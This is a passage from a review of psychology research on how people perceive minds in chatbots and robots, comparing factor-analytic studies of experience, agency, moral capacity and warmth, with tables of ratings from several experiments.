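| Emotional (Chen's factors) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological (Chen's factors) | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Mind (Weisman's categories) | 5.05 | 4.56 |
| Heart (Weisman's categories) | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| Body (Weisman's categories) | 2.00 | 1.55 |

The two results don't conflict. Weisman's body category includes having a personality, intentions, joy and free will, and people who have just heard a model described as a friend might well attribute more of these to it. Scores on the narrower physiological factor did not change, although they could have risen by nearly six points. People who came to see more emotion in language models did not also come to see more hunger or tiredness in them. This is the best evidence that people separate bodily feeling from emotion when they judge chatbots.

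The effect remained after the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, such as having a personality and understanding how others are feeling, so participants were not just repeating the video. However, Stone found that describing language models in human-like or computational terms in a news story made no difference to how people rated the models' minds, so a brief change of description doesn't always have this effect.

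The companion video also raised ratings of how human-like language models are, to 2.62, compared with 2.15 in the other groups. It did not make people trust the models more. On a single question about trust in the models' outputs, its viewers averaged 4.31, while viewers of the tool video averaged 4.77 and the other two groups fell in between. The tool video described what language models are good for, which is itself a reason to trust their outputs, so this difference doesn't mean that seeing more mind in a model lowers trust.

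In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect of the companion video. Ratings of five cognitive capacities had dropped from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of five items from the emotional factor had barely changed (2.14 and 2.19). Those five "emotional" items were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is an emotion. The follow-up included only these ten capacities and none from the physiological factor, so it could not test whether the third factor would reappear.

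This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, after seeing each one answered by a fictional model called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no reliable difference overall. It mattered only when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for inconsistent ones, but among people who had watched the machine video it fell from 87% to 57%.

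### Applying the four tests

At least outside chatbots, the strongest argument for separating bodily sensation from emotion is that neither reduces to the other. In Weisman's studies, hunger has almost no loading on the heart factor, so ratings of guilt and pride do little to predict ratings of hunger. For chatbots, the companion video gives some support for the separation, but the factor analysis is hard to interpret because the physiological ratings hardly vary.

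It is less certain that the body factor concerns the mind. Pain and fear are clearly mental states, but a low rating for hunger may mean only that people think a robot isn't alive. In *Extraordinary entities*, a review of how people think about robots, Weisman (2022) concludes that adults explain robots' behavior in terms of goals, perception and memory and do not treat robots as subject to biological forces such as illness and growth. Researchers could test this explanation by adding items that are biological but not mental, such as growing or catching a disease. If these loaded on the same factor as hunger and pain, the factor would be at least partly about life rather than mind.

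Replication results are mixed. The three factors reappeared in all four of Weisman's studies, and Weisman, Dweck and Markman report in a later paper that US children make the same distinctions by the age of 7 to 9. In 2021, however, Weisman and a larger team found that people in different cultures all separate bodily sensation from cognition, but that emotion forms its own group only in some cultures. This candidate for a third dimension depends on emotion being a separate group. Malle's studies, all with US participants, also produced three dimensions, but one of them combined hunger, pain, anger and joy.

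Separating bodily sensation from emotion has the least support when it comes to predicting other judgments. Among the 470 participants, average ratings on Weisman's body and heart categories correlated equally with how human-like people found language models (.49 for both), while mind correlated less (.36). Knowing whether someone credits a model with bodily feelings or with social emotions would not help predict how human-like they find it. Weisman and colleagues suggested in 2017 that people might be comfortable with machines that perceive and think, but unsettled by machines with bodily or social-emotional capacities. They did not test this, and even if they are right, a single dimension of experience would predict the discomfort just as well, because body and heart would have the same effect.

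## Moral judgment and planning as separate from thinking

Agency may also consist of two dimensions. Psychologists usually count both self-direction (setting goals, resisting temptation, telling right from wrong) and information processing (remembering, reasoning, communicating) as agency, and machines can be much better at one than the other. A chess program can calculate further ahead than any person, but it did not choose to play chess and can't decide to do something else. If people judge the two separately, a robot's middling score for agency could be the average of a high rating and a low one.

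Kozak, Marsh and Wegner reported a split of this kind in 2006, a year before Wegner and others published the two-dimensional account. As Malle summarizes their analysis, ten capacities formed three factors:

- *Emotion:* feelings, emotion, pain and pleasure.
- *Intention:* doing things on purpose, planning and having goals.
- *Cognition:* consciousness, memory and thought.

Planning, memory and thought all came under agency in the 2007 survey, but here planning belonged to a different factor from memory and thought. However, ten items are few for three factors, and none of them was about morality. The three intention items are also close enough in meaning that people might rate them alike for that reason alone.

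*What do i think you're doing?*, a page in the open-science project FORRT's catalog of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2006 research, by Hin and Feldman in 2021. They tested a different claim from the same paper, that people who see more mind in someone are more likely to describe that person's actions by their purpose ("securing the house") than by their mechanics ("turning a key"). They found a correlation of .08, compared with .30 in the original. This is a reason for some caution about the 2006 results, but it does not show whether intention and cognition are separate.

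### Conduct and information

Malle suspected that the 2007 list was too short to reveal the structure of agency. It had no items about perception and only one about morality. For his first study, he kept most of the 2007 capacities but replaced "thought" with believing, knowing, deliberating and reasoning. He replaced "morality" with having moral obligations, having values, deserving praise or blame, and deserving punishment. He also added four items about perception and imagination, which brought the total to 28.

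Each of 160 undergraduates rated one of 16 targets, including a robot, a rabbit, a city council and a large company. They rated statements such as "The most advanced robot in 2050 can feel joy" from 0 (definitely not true) to 7 (definitely true). Malle excluded two people with illegible answers and ten who gave nearly the same rating to everything, leaving 148. Parallel analysis, which compares the real data with shuffled data, supported three factors that together accounted for 67.3% of the variation.

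In the second study, 415 people recruited online rated an average adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on 54 capacities. The longer list could have split the three factors into more, but it did not. The three factors together accounted for 65.2% of the variation. A fourth would have added less than 5%, and the few items that loaded on it loaded almost as highly on the others.

| Factor | Typical items in Study 1 | Typical items in Study 2 |
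|---|---|---|
| Affect | Hunger, pain, anger, joy | Pain, stress, compassion, loving people |
| Moral and mental regulation | Shame, values, obligations, deliberating, choosing | Upholding values, understanding others' goals, setting goals |
| Reality interaction | Perceiving, remembering, knowing, communicating | Seeing, learning, moving, communicating |

Affect roughly matches the older experience dimension, and the other two factors divide agency. "Thinking" is split between them, since deliberating groups with moral obligations, while knowing and remembering group with perception. The division is closer to one between governing one's own conduct and keeping track of the world.

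To find out how separate the two halves are, Malle used an *oblique rotation*, which allows factors to correlate. Moral and mental regulation correlated only .21 with affect but .42 with reality interaction. The .42 correlation is substantial, as one would expect between two parts of the same older dimension.

Whether a correlation of .42 is low enough to justify two scores depends on how much information a single score would lose. If a researcher standardized the two scores and averaged them into one agency score, the average would account for (1 + .42)/2, or 71%, of the variation in each score and lose the other 29%. In the four other samples where Malle kept three factors, the correlation ranged from .30 to .48, so the loss would be between 26% and 35%. A researcher who only wants to know whether people see more agency in a robot than in a cat can probably accept that loss. It's a bigger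 problem for someone studying a chatbot that knows a great deal but may have no moral sense.

### The same three groups under other names

Weisman's studies of body, heart and mind came out after Malle had collected these data. He matched body with his own factor of affect, heart with moral and mental regulation, and mind with reality interaction. The match is good for the moral items but worse for joy and love, which loaded mainly on heart in Weisman's first study but belong to affect in Malle's studies.

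If the match is broadly right, the two proposals can't be combined to make four dimensions, because both describe the same three groups. One splits experience into bodily feeling and emotion, and the other splits agency into conduct and information. They would differ on whether the middle group is mainly emotional or mainly moral, and its most stable items fit the moral description better.

For his last study, Malle pooled 62 capacities that he or others had used at least twice, and kept 42. He preferred items that had loaded strongly on one of the three factors and weakly on the other two. When 304 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a home robot or a military robot, the three factors appeared again and accounted for 71.1% of the variation. This result is weaker confirmation than the second study's, because Malle had already removed many of the items that might have blurred the three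 groups, which made a clean result more likely.

### Capacities people want in a robot

Another 159 people in the last study rated which of the 42 capacities they would *like* a home robot or a military robot to have. Malle kept five factors for this group, all of similar size. Affect split into negative feelings (anger, stress, pain) and positive or social ones (happiness, gratitude, friendship). Moral and mental regulation split into moral judgment and social cognition (working out what others think and want).

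The question people are asked could change the number of dimensions found. When people judge what a target *can* feel, they rely on what kind of thing it is. Someone who thinks a toddler can be happy will also think it can be angry, and someone who thinks a robot feels nothing will deny both, so ratings of happiness and anger rise and fall together. Ratings of what people *want* a target to feel don't have to follow this pattern. A person who would like a cheerful robot to look after an elderly parent probably wouldn't like an angry one, so the rating for happiness no longer helps to predict the rating for anger.

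The same reasoning applies to morality. One person might want a home robot to notice when someone is upset but not to pass judgment on the family. Another might want a military robot to refuse an unlawful order but not care whether it can guess what soldiers are thinking. More generally, Malle suggests the structure may depend on whether people see the target as friend or foe, and on what they need the ratings for.

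However, the people who judged what a target can do rated humans or robots, while the people who said what they wanted rated only robots. A wider range of targets tends to give fewer factors, so the last study can't separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the question.

People in two earlier samples, of 100 and 99, had also rated which capacities they would like a home robot to have, and Malle kept three factors in both. The affect factor now covered only negative feelings, and the moral factor included positive social emotions. Five factors appeared in only one of the three samples asked this question, and that sample had fewer than four people per item. In any case, wanting a robot never to get angry is a preference about its design, not a perception of its mind, so the five factors don't add to the dimensions needed to describe mind perception.

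### An assistant that chooses its own goals

Pauketat and colleagues tested whether people separate self-direction from feeling in an AI system, and their analysis also bears on whether people separate it from thinking. The 2,702 participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Corion's job was the same in every version of the text.

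In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient version felt nothing. The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256) varied only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) used all four combinations, and the fourth left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience" in case they had their own associations.

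Participants then rated Corion from 0 to 100 on three sets of six capacities. The autonomy set included controlling itself and deciding its own goals. The sentience set included feeling pain and perceiving with its senses. The third set was an existing scale of general mind perception, with items such as "having feelings" and "thinking analytically".

When the text left one capacity unspecified, people inferred it from the other. Describing Corion as autonomous raised its average autonomy rating from 12 to 75, but also raised its sentience rating by about 30 points. Describing it as sentient raised its sentience rating from 6 to 69 and its autonomy rating by about 37 points. In the third experiment, where the text specified both capacities, each description had much less effect on the other capacity's rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on perceived autonomy was .73 for the autonomy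 description and only .05 for the sentience description.

Pauketat and colleagues found three dimensions in these ratings. Sentience accounted for the most variation, and autonomy was separate from it. The researchers compare this result with the three dimensions in Kozak's and Malle's work. The remaining dimension is presumably about thinking, because the general scale's items about feeling would tend to group with sentience, leaving items such as "thinking analytically". If so, people distinguish an assistant that reasons well from one that chooses what to reason about.

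The experiments made this result more likely than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers described some Corions as autonomous but without feeling, and others as having feelings but no autonomy, which makes those ratings diverge. Corion's intellectual work never changed. The three factors are therefore good evidence that people can judge these capacities separately when a text prompts them to, but weaker evidence that they do so with the assistants they use. The experiments also had no separate measure of moral judgment, so they can support only the planning half of this candidate.

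### Where moral judgment belongs

Hristova and Grinberg (2017), in *Moral Action Changes Mind Perception for Human and Artificial Moral Agents*, did include moral capacities. They asked 57 people about Mark, who lives in the year 2100. Some read that Mark was a young man, and others that he was an "artificial human" made of organic parts identical to natural ones, including the brain. A third group read the second description with "robot" in place of "human". Participants answered 32 questions covering 15 capacities. One was moral agency, which consisted of knowing right from wrong, trying to do the right thing and being responsible for one's actions.

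Three factors had eigenvalues above 1 and together accounted for 77.4% of the variation. The researchers named them experience, agency and cognition. Moral agency fell under agency, along with self-control, communication and understanding what others think and feel. Planning fell under cognition, with perception and reasoning. This agrees with Malle that agency has two parts, but Malle grouped planning with the moral capacities.

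The average ratings, from 1 to 7, differed mainly on experience:

| Target | Experience | Agency | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Artificial human | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Humanoid robot | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The human and the robot differed significantly only in experience. People saw the robot as no worse than the human at telling right from wrong or at thinking, so this comparison gives no evidence that they judge these two abilities separately in robots. But the robot, Mark, had a working copy of a human brain, and people might judge a robot with an ordinary computer differently.

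In a second experiment, 60 new participants first read that Mark had killed one technician to save five others from a runaway container. The analysis again gave three factors, but moral agency now grouped with planning, beliefs, desires, consciousness and emotions. Perception and reasoning now grouped with hunger, pain and other feelings.

Hristova and Grinberg conclude that learning about a moral action reorganizes how people perceive a mind. That may be true, and average ratings of agency, moral agency and beliefs did differ reliably between the experiments. But each analysis used about four participants per capacity. With so few people, capacities can group into different factors by chance, even if people perceive minds the same way in both experiments.

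The studies agree more about moral judgment than about planning:

| Study | Planning or goals group with | Moral judgment groups with |
|---|---|---|
| Kozak and colleagues | Doing things on purpose | No moral items |
| Malle, Study 1 | Obligations, choosing | Planning, deliberating |
| Weisman and colleagues, Study 1 | Perception, memory | Guilt, self-restraint |
| Hristova and Grinberg, Experiment 1 | Perception, reasoning | Self-control, understanding others |
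| Hristova and Grinberg, Experiment 2 | Moral agency, beliefs, desires | Planning, beliefs, desires |

In these studies, planning appears on both sides of the division, but moral judgment never groups with perception. If agency has a separable part, moral judgment is a better marker of it than planning.

In the first experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, 429 participants read about a social robot named George. Half read that George could detect and show emotions, and half that it had no emotional abilities. In one version of the story, George's caretaker re-oiled its circuits. In the other, he stabbed a scalpel into its sensors because he envied the robot's creator. Participants then rated George's mental capacities using items from the 2007 survey.

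This experiment at first gave a third factor, "emotion understanding and morality". When the researchers limited the analysis to two factors, only five items remained under agency, compared with seven in 2007, so at least two of the old agency items had moved to experience. Given the name of the third factor, these probably included morality and recognizing emotions.

The third factor may partly reflect the story participants read. Half of them read that George could detect emotions and half that it could not, which must have made ratings of emotion recognition differ sharply between the groups. People may also have thought that a robot unable to notice distress could hardly know right from wrong. The second experiment, with 677 people and slightly different texts, produced the same two factors as the reduced analysis. The third factor therefore comes from one sample, and the researchers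 did not test whether it predicted anything.

Reducing the analysis to two factors also made the results harder to interpret. In the first experiment, describing George as emotional raised its experience score by about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale and barely changed its agency score. If the experience score includes morality, it can't show whether participants thought the emotional robot had a better moral sense or just more feelings.

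### Knowing right from wrong and being good

All these findings concern moral *capacity*, the perceived ability to tell right from wrong and act on the difference. Moral *goodness* is a trait that someone with this capacity may lack, such as a con artist who can tell right from wrong. Finding a factor for moral capacity therefore does not establish one for goodness, or for traits such as honesty.

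Dr. Richardson is a similar case. In the second experiment, the text made clear that he knew he was harming the robot, yet participants rated him as much less prosocial than when he looked after it. They were judging what sort of person he was, and his knowledge of the harm probably made their judgment harsher.

Questionnaires often blur the distinction between the capacity to tell right from wrong and the disposition to do what is right. The 2007 survey defined morality as telling right from wrong *and* trying to do the right thing, and Hristova and Grinberg also included both. Someone who thinks a robot understands morality but ignores it has no good way to answer the 2007 question. Differences in how participants resolve this ambiguity could partly explain why "morality" falls under different factors in different studies.

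Malle reduces the problem by asking what a target is capable of. But his items include "upholding values", and when people are asked what they would *like* a robot to do, wanting it to be able to uphold values is hard to tell apart from wanting it to be good. This may be another reason why moral judgment formed its own factor in the sample that produced five factors. People can agree that a robot should behave well and still disagree about how much it should understand of their private thoughts.

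How people judge a machine's character may in turn depend on what they think it is capable of. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed less moral character to AIs than to humans in both virtuous and vicious scenarios. One explanation is that people see a machine's good or bad behavior as something its makers built in. If so, they would give it little credit or blame unless they believed it could make moral choices.

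### How well the split holds up

The evidence favors dividing agency into two parts. Based on the correlations Malle reports, a combined agency score loses between a quarter and a third of the variation in each part. The single dimension that Tzelios and colleagues found is weak evidence against this division, because only one of the three agency items in their fourth study, memory, could have represented reality interaction, and one item can't form a factor.

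Of the candidates, this one is the most clearly about the mind. Planning and moral judgment are mental capacities, and unlike hunger, neither depends on having a body or being alive. Two items in Malle's first study, "deserving praise or blame" and "deserving punishment", are judgments about how to treat the target. But his second study used items such as "praising moral actions" and found much the same factor, so the result doesn't seem to depend on those two.

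Studies have repeatedly found three factors but disagree about what each one contains. The most consistent results come from one researcher, who chose the items for the last study partly because they had fitted the same three factors before. Other researchers found three factors that divide mental capacities differently, and some studies, including studies of ChatGPT, still find only two. None of the studies that split agency asked about a chatbot that participants had used. Chatbots would be an unusually good test of this split, because they are very knowledgeable and communicate fluently, but people may well doubt that they have any moral understanding or goals of their own.

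There is some evidence that autonomy predicts reactions that intelligence alone does not. In the first experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of the harm AI might do by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Autonomy also raised these ratings slightly in the third and fourth experiments. Corion did the same intellectual work whether or not it was autonomous, so a difference in skill can't easily explain the result.

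The sentient Corion also made AI seem more harmful in the second experiment, where the text did not mention autonomy. Once the text specified whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer had this effect. The researchers suggest that people had assumed a sentient assistant would also be autonomous, and that this assumed autonomy worried them. However, autonomy did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that varied it.

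Autonomy also made people somewhat more willing to agree with statements such as "AIs deserve respect." In the fourth and largest experiment, autonomy and sentience had about the same effect on such views (.02 for both, on the scale from 0 to 1). This complicates the usual pairing of agency with responsibility and experience with protection from harm. People may respect a being's choices as well as its feelings, but the autonomous Corion also seemed more sentient, which could explain part of the effect.

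There is less evidence on moral capacity, because the link between agency and punishment in the 2007 survey is partly circular. In Hristova and Grinberg's first experiment, people blamed the human and the robot about equally and also saw them as about equally capable of moral agency. This fits the idea that moral capacity drives blame, but can't demonstrate it because neither rating differed between the two. A better test would describe two chatbots with equal knowledge, only one of which understands that lying is wrong, and ask people how much each is to blame for the same lie.

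## Warmth and prosociality

Dividing agency or experience into finer groups of capacities leaves out how people expect a mind to use those capacities. A chatbot that can plan ahead and recognize distress could use both abilities to comfort someone or to cheat them. *Warmth* is how friendly and well-intentioned a mind seems toward others, and *prosociality* is the part of warmth that covers how ready it seems to help them.

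### Warmth and competence in judgments of people

Research on how people judge each other uses its own two dimensions. In the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues set out in 2002, people judge a stranger or a social group on warmth (do they mean well?) and competence (can they carry out their intentions?). *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* applies Fiske's questionnaire to a robot. The questionnaire measures warmth with words such as "friendly", "well-intentioned" and "sincere", and competence with words such as "capable", "efficient" and "intelligent".

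The model also covers the causes and effects of these impressions. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) explains that people tend to see those whose interests align with their own as warm, and those with high status as competent. According to *Embodied Digital Technologies*, a study of how people see robots and users of prostheses, people pity and help those who seem warm but incompetent, and envy or mistrust those who seem competent but cold. Some researchers split warmth further into sociability and morality, since a friendly person can be dishonest.

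### The claim that warmth is experience

Warmth can be a third dimension only if it differs from experience. Waytz and Norton (2014), in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, come close to equating the two. They write that agency and experience "conceptually map on to" competence and warmth, because thinking is central to agency and competence, and emotion to experience and warmth. But they add that the constructs are not identical, and they use "cognition" and "emotion" in their own experiments to avoid confusion.

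Those experiments are about jobs. In the first, 103 people who did small paid tasks online were more comfortable with robots taking over "thinking" tasks (3.17 on a seven-point scale) than "feeling" tasks (2.57). In another, 54 people read about jobs such as heart surgeon and accountant, which Waytz and Norton described to some as requiring thought and to others as requiring emotion. People were more comfortable with a robot doing the job when the description emphasized thought (4.01 against 3.34). These results confirm that people associate robots with thinking more than with feeling, but they don't show that warmth is the same as experience, because a job that requires "feeling" might require kindness, real emotion or both.

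By definition, experience includes any feeling, whether affection, hatred or pleasure in someone else's pain, while warmth includes only goodwill.

### A cruel person and a kind assistant

A man who humiliates a rival out of jealousy is full of rage beforehand, enjoys the act and may be ashamed afterward. These feelings make him high on experience, but people wouldn't call him warm.

Research on animals suggests that people judge cruelty separately from the capacity to feel. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) found that people gave harmful animals less moral standing, or moral concern, independently of how intelligent the animals seemed and how capable of pain or pleasure. If a harmful disposition were just a lack of capacity to feel, the effect should have disappeared once the researchers took that capacity into account. This evidence is indirect, because moral standing is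 not a rating of warmth.

People may also credit the cruel man with less feeling than the example assumes. *Moral typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) found in seven studies that people saw those who do good, and those who do evil, as less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them. This is a problem for the claim that warmth is experience, which implies that kind people should seem more able to suffer and cruel people less able. In the six studies in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, people gave harmful agents less moral standing, and lower perceived agency helped to explain why. Cruelty therefore seems to lower perceived agency, the dimension that Waytz and Norton pair with competence.

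The opposite case is an assistant that always tries to help but seems to feel nothing. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, asked 151 people in London libraries and cafés to rate robots from 0 to 100. Some read about robots with commercial jobs, such as guiding customers around a store, and others about robots with social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company:

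| Robot's role | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Commercial | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| Not stated | 11.6 | 64.6 |

A caring role nearly doubled the emotion rating and left cognition unchanged, as expected if warmth and experience are connected. But the emotion rating was still only about a quarter of the way up the scale. Warmth ratings can go much higher. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, caregivers who talked about their problems to the humanoid robot Pepper rated its friendliness and warmth at 5.92 out of 7 on average. The comparison is loose, since the caregivers had met a robot and the Londoners had only read about one, but it suggests that people can find a machine very warm without thinking that it feels much.

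### What makes an AI system seem warm

McKee and colleagues ran nine studies with 3,300 people in total. In two of them, 212 people wrote freely about AI systems such as Siri, Netflix's recommendations and hiring tools, and a program counted words related to different kinds of impression. In the first of these two studies, 9.4% of what people wrote concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. These shares were high compared with other common topics, so people think about an AI system's intentions without being asked to.

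Another 154 people rated 15 systems on a five-point scale:

| Type of system | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 3.11 | 3.68 |
| Recommender systems | 2.70 | 3.27 |
| Game opponents | 2.66 | 3.65 |

Game opponents seemed about as competent as assistants but much less warm. Systems also seemed warmer the more their interests appeared to match people's. However, McKee and colleagues apparently measured shared interests by asking whether a system was "good for society". This is close in meaning to "well-intentioned", one of their two items for warmth, so some of the relationship may come from the similarity between the questions.

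Experiments avoid part of this problem. In one, about 900 people read a short text about a fictional system called Rho. One version said its designers had made it "find it rewarding to help a partner win games", and the other said it found beating its opponents rewarding. The helpful version seemed slightly more aligned with people's interests (3.31 against 3.15), which made it seem slightly warmer. Both versions hint equally at feeling, since Rho finds something rewarding in each, so the difference in warmth must come from its goal. In a similar experiment, describing Rho as able to act without a prompt made it seem more autonomous, which made it seem more competent. This supports the other half of the mapping, between agency and competence.

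In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with Rho for real money. Each player received 10 tokens and could give any number of them to the other, who got five tokens for each one given. Each player would end up with 50 tokens if both gave everything, but only 10 if both gave nothing. A selfish player would still give nothing, because giving always reduced the giver's own total. The researchers had trained three versions of Rho that differed in alignment, or how much weight they gave the other player's rewards, and told participants which kind they would face. Before seeing Rho make any choices, participants rated the least aligned version 2.26 for warmth and the most aligned 3.08.

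People who gave more tokens in the first round rated Rho as warmer but not more competent. McKee and colleagues describe this as warmth predicting cooperation. But participants chose how much to give before they rated Rho, so some may have called it warm to justify their generosity.

Studies of chatbots have also varied warmth separately from competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) compared three levels of warmth and three of competence. Going from the lowest to the highest level of warmth raised perceived warmth by 2.83 points and perceived competence by 0.40. The same change in competence raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and perceived warmth by 0.86. Competence may affect perceived warmth more than warmth affects perceived competence if people judge warmth partly by helpfulness, because a chatbot needs some competence to be helpful.

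In *Watching AI Think* (2026), some participants could see a chatbot's "thinking" as well as its replies. When this text was emotionally supportive, participants rated the chatbot 4.71 for warmth, compared with 4.01 when there was no such text. Ratings of competence did not differ reliably.

A warmer manner can also change which capacities people see in a chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust*, a warmer manner raised perceived cognitive empathy (the ability to understand what someone else is feeling) by up to 1.33 points. In the 2007 survey, recognizing emotions was part of agency. So a warm chatbot may seem to understand feelings, which is different from seeming to have them.

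### Metaphors for AI

Perceived warmth and competence can also move in opposite directions over time. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...", and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Over this period, the warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41% and their human-likeness by 34%, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. Growing enthusiasm for AI can't explain this pattern, because it should have raised perceived competence too.

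The researchers calculated warmth from the metaphors instead of asking participants to rate it. They used a language model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how much closer it was to warm words than to cold ones. To measure human-likeness, they used another model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like by this test.

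The method makes some strange errors, such as scoring "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors matter less in an average of a thousand answers, but they could distort the trend if people's choice of words changed for reasons unrelated to warmth. The 41% increase is also hard to interpret. Warmth scores run from -1 to 1, so the same change gives a much larger percentage when the starting average is close to zero.

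Warmth and human-likeness were only weakly related in individual metaphors (a correlation of .17). Library metaphors tended to be warm but not human-like, while "thief" was human-like but cold. Warmth and competence were also among the best predictors of trust in AI, and predicted it about as well as frequency of use did. However, Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much feeling people saw in AI, so the increase in warmth could reflect a growing belief that AI has feelings, a growing belief that it is helpful, or neither.

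### Choosing a partner

The best evidence that warmth affects behavior comes from a video game called Coins. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 people played it with AI agents. A person and an agent, each assigned a color, moved around a small room collecting colored coins. Each coin earned one point for whoever picked it up, but if it was the other player's color, the other player lost two points.

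The researchers trained a selfish agent to maximize only its own score and a prosocial one to aim for an even split, which it did by learning to leave the other player's coins alone. They also made a clumsy version of each by overriding a random half of its moves. Participants rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the unaltered agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. Since the agents had no face or voice and only moved around and picked up coins, participants must have inferred warmth from how the agents treated them.

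In the first two studies, participants played with all four agents and said which they preferred. The second study added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In the third, each participant played once with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The table shows how well two kinds of information explained these choices, on a scale where 1 is a perfect explanation. The third study used a different formula, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

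| Study | People | Explained by which agents they played | Explained by ratings of warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | .36 | .44 |
| 2 | 99 | .40 | .50 |
| 3 | 301 | .19 | .24 |

Ratings of warmth and competence also explained participants' choices better than their own scores did, and still helped explain them when the researchers included both in the same model. Warmth accounted for most of this effect. Competence did not reliably affect choices in the third study, and in the first two, people preferred agents that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues had not expected this. It probably happened because a skillful selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins than a clumsy one.

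In the third study, people rated the agent before they learned that they would have a choice, so they could not have been justifying a decision they had already made. Warmth therefore comes closer to passing the prediction test here than in the token game. But the researchers compared warmth with scores, not with perceived agency and experience, so these studies can't show that it adds to the two known dimensions. Participants may also have used warmth ratings to express like or dislike. One participant, who reported "anger and hatred towards this green character", probably would not have called the agent warm for any reason.

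### The Robotic Social Attributes Scale

When Carpinella and colleagues developed a questionnaire specifically for robots in 2017, they found three factors, one of which was warmth. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) lists all 18 items:

| Factor | Items |
|---|---|
| Warmth | Happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional |
| Competence | Capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable |
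| Discomfort | Scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive |

This is weak evidence for a dimension of warmth alongside agency and experience. The developers define warmth as whether someone intends to help or harm, and only "compassionate" clearly fits that definition. "Happy", "feeling" and "emotional" describe experience, and "organic" describes living things. Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database rate the scale 85% overall but judge that its items do not capture what the developers set out to measure. A high correlation between this scale's warmth score and perceived experience would be weak evidence about the kind assistant, because the warmth score includes items about feeling.

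Words about harmful intentions, such as "aggressive" and "dangerous", fell under discomfort instead. But discomfort also includes "strange" and "awkward", which have nothing to do with intentions, and "scary" and "awful", which describe people's reactions to a robot more than anything in its mind. Discomfort is therefore a poor candidate for a third dimension of perceived mind, even though it is a separate factor.

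*Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2017) tested the scale with people who handed objects to a robot. The items within each factor again correlated with one another. This supports the scale's reliability, but it doesn't settle whether the warmth items measure good intentions or feeling.

### Seven targets and 21 pairs of adjectives

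Testing whether warmth reduces to experience requires ratings of both from the same people, which Takahashi and colleagues collected from 500 Japanese participants aged 17 to 75. Each participant rated an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey. They also rated each target on 21 scales between opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm.

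The first factor from the adjectives, emotion, accounted for 55.1% of the variation, and the second, intelligence, accounted for 14.3%. "Warm" (.83), "kind" (.85) and "friendly" (.82) loaded on the emotion factor, along with "human-like" (.76) and "emotional" (.73). Scores on this factor correlated .80 with experience, as measured by the capacities.

This counts against a separate dimension of warmth, because the questionnaire items "nice", "friendly", "kind" and "warm" are close enough in meaning that they could have formed a factor for that reason alone. Instead, the first two factors accounted for 71% of the variation in "warm", 78% in "kind" and 76% in "friendly", and the third added no more than about 2% to any of them. The third factor explained only 4.9% of the variation overall, and its highest loadings were for "natural" (.47) and "simple" (.44).

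Takahashi and colleagues set the third factor aside because it did not correlate with experience or agency. That is a weak reason, since a new dimension might not correlate with either. The better reason is that the factor is about being natural or simple, and neither is obviously a mental quality.

The results show less clearly whether warmth belongs with *experience* in particular. The published loadings are unrotated, and all 21 adjectives load positively on the first factor, including "intelligent" (.63) and "rational" (.73). All 18 capacities also load positively on the factor called experience, including self-control (.75). The correlation of .80 is therefore between two broad scales that each partly reflect both dimensions.

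Turning the axes of the adjective factors by 45 degrees separates the two dimensions better, and is within a few degrees of the angle that a standard method of rotation (varimax) would choose. The new loadings are the difference and the sum of the old ones, each divided by the square root of 2. For "kind", with old loadings of .854 and .233, they are .44 and .77:

| Adjective | Emotion, after rotation | Intelligence, after rotation |
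|---|---|---|
| Biological | .81 | -.01 |
| Friendly | .79 | .37 |
| Emotional | .78 | .25 |
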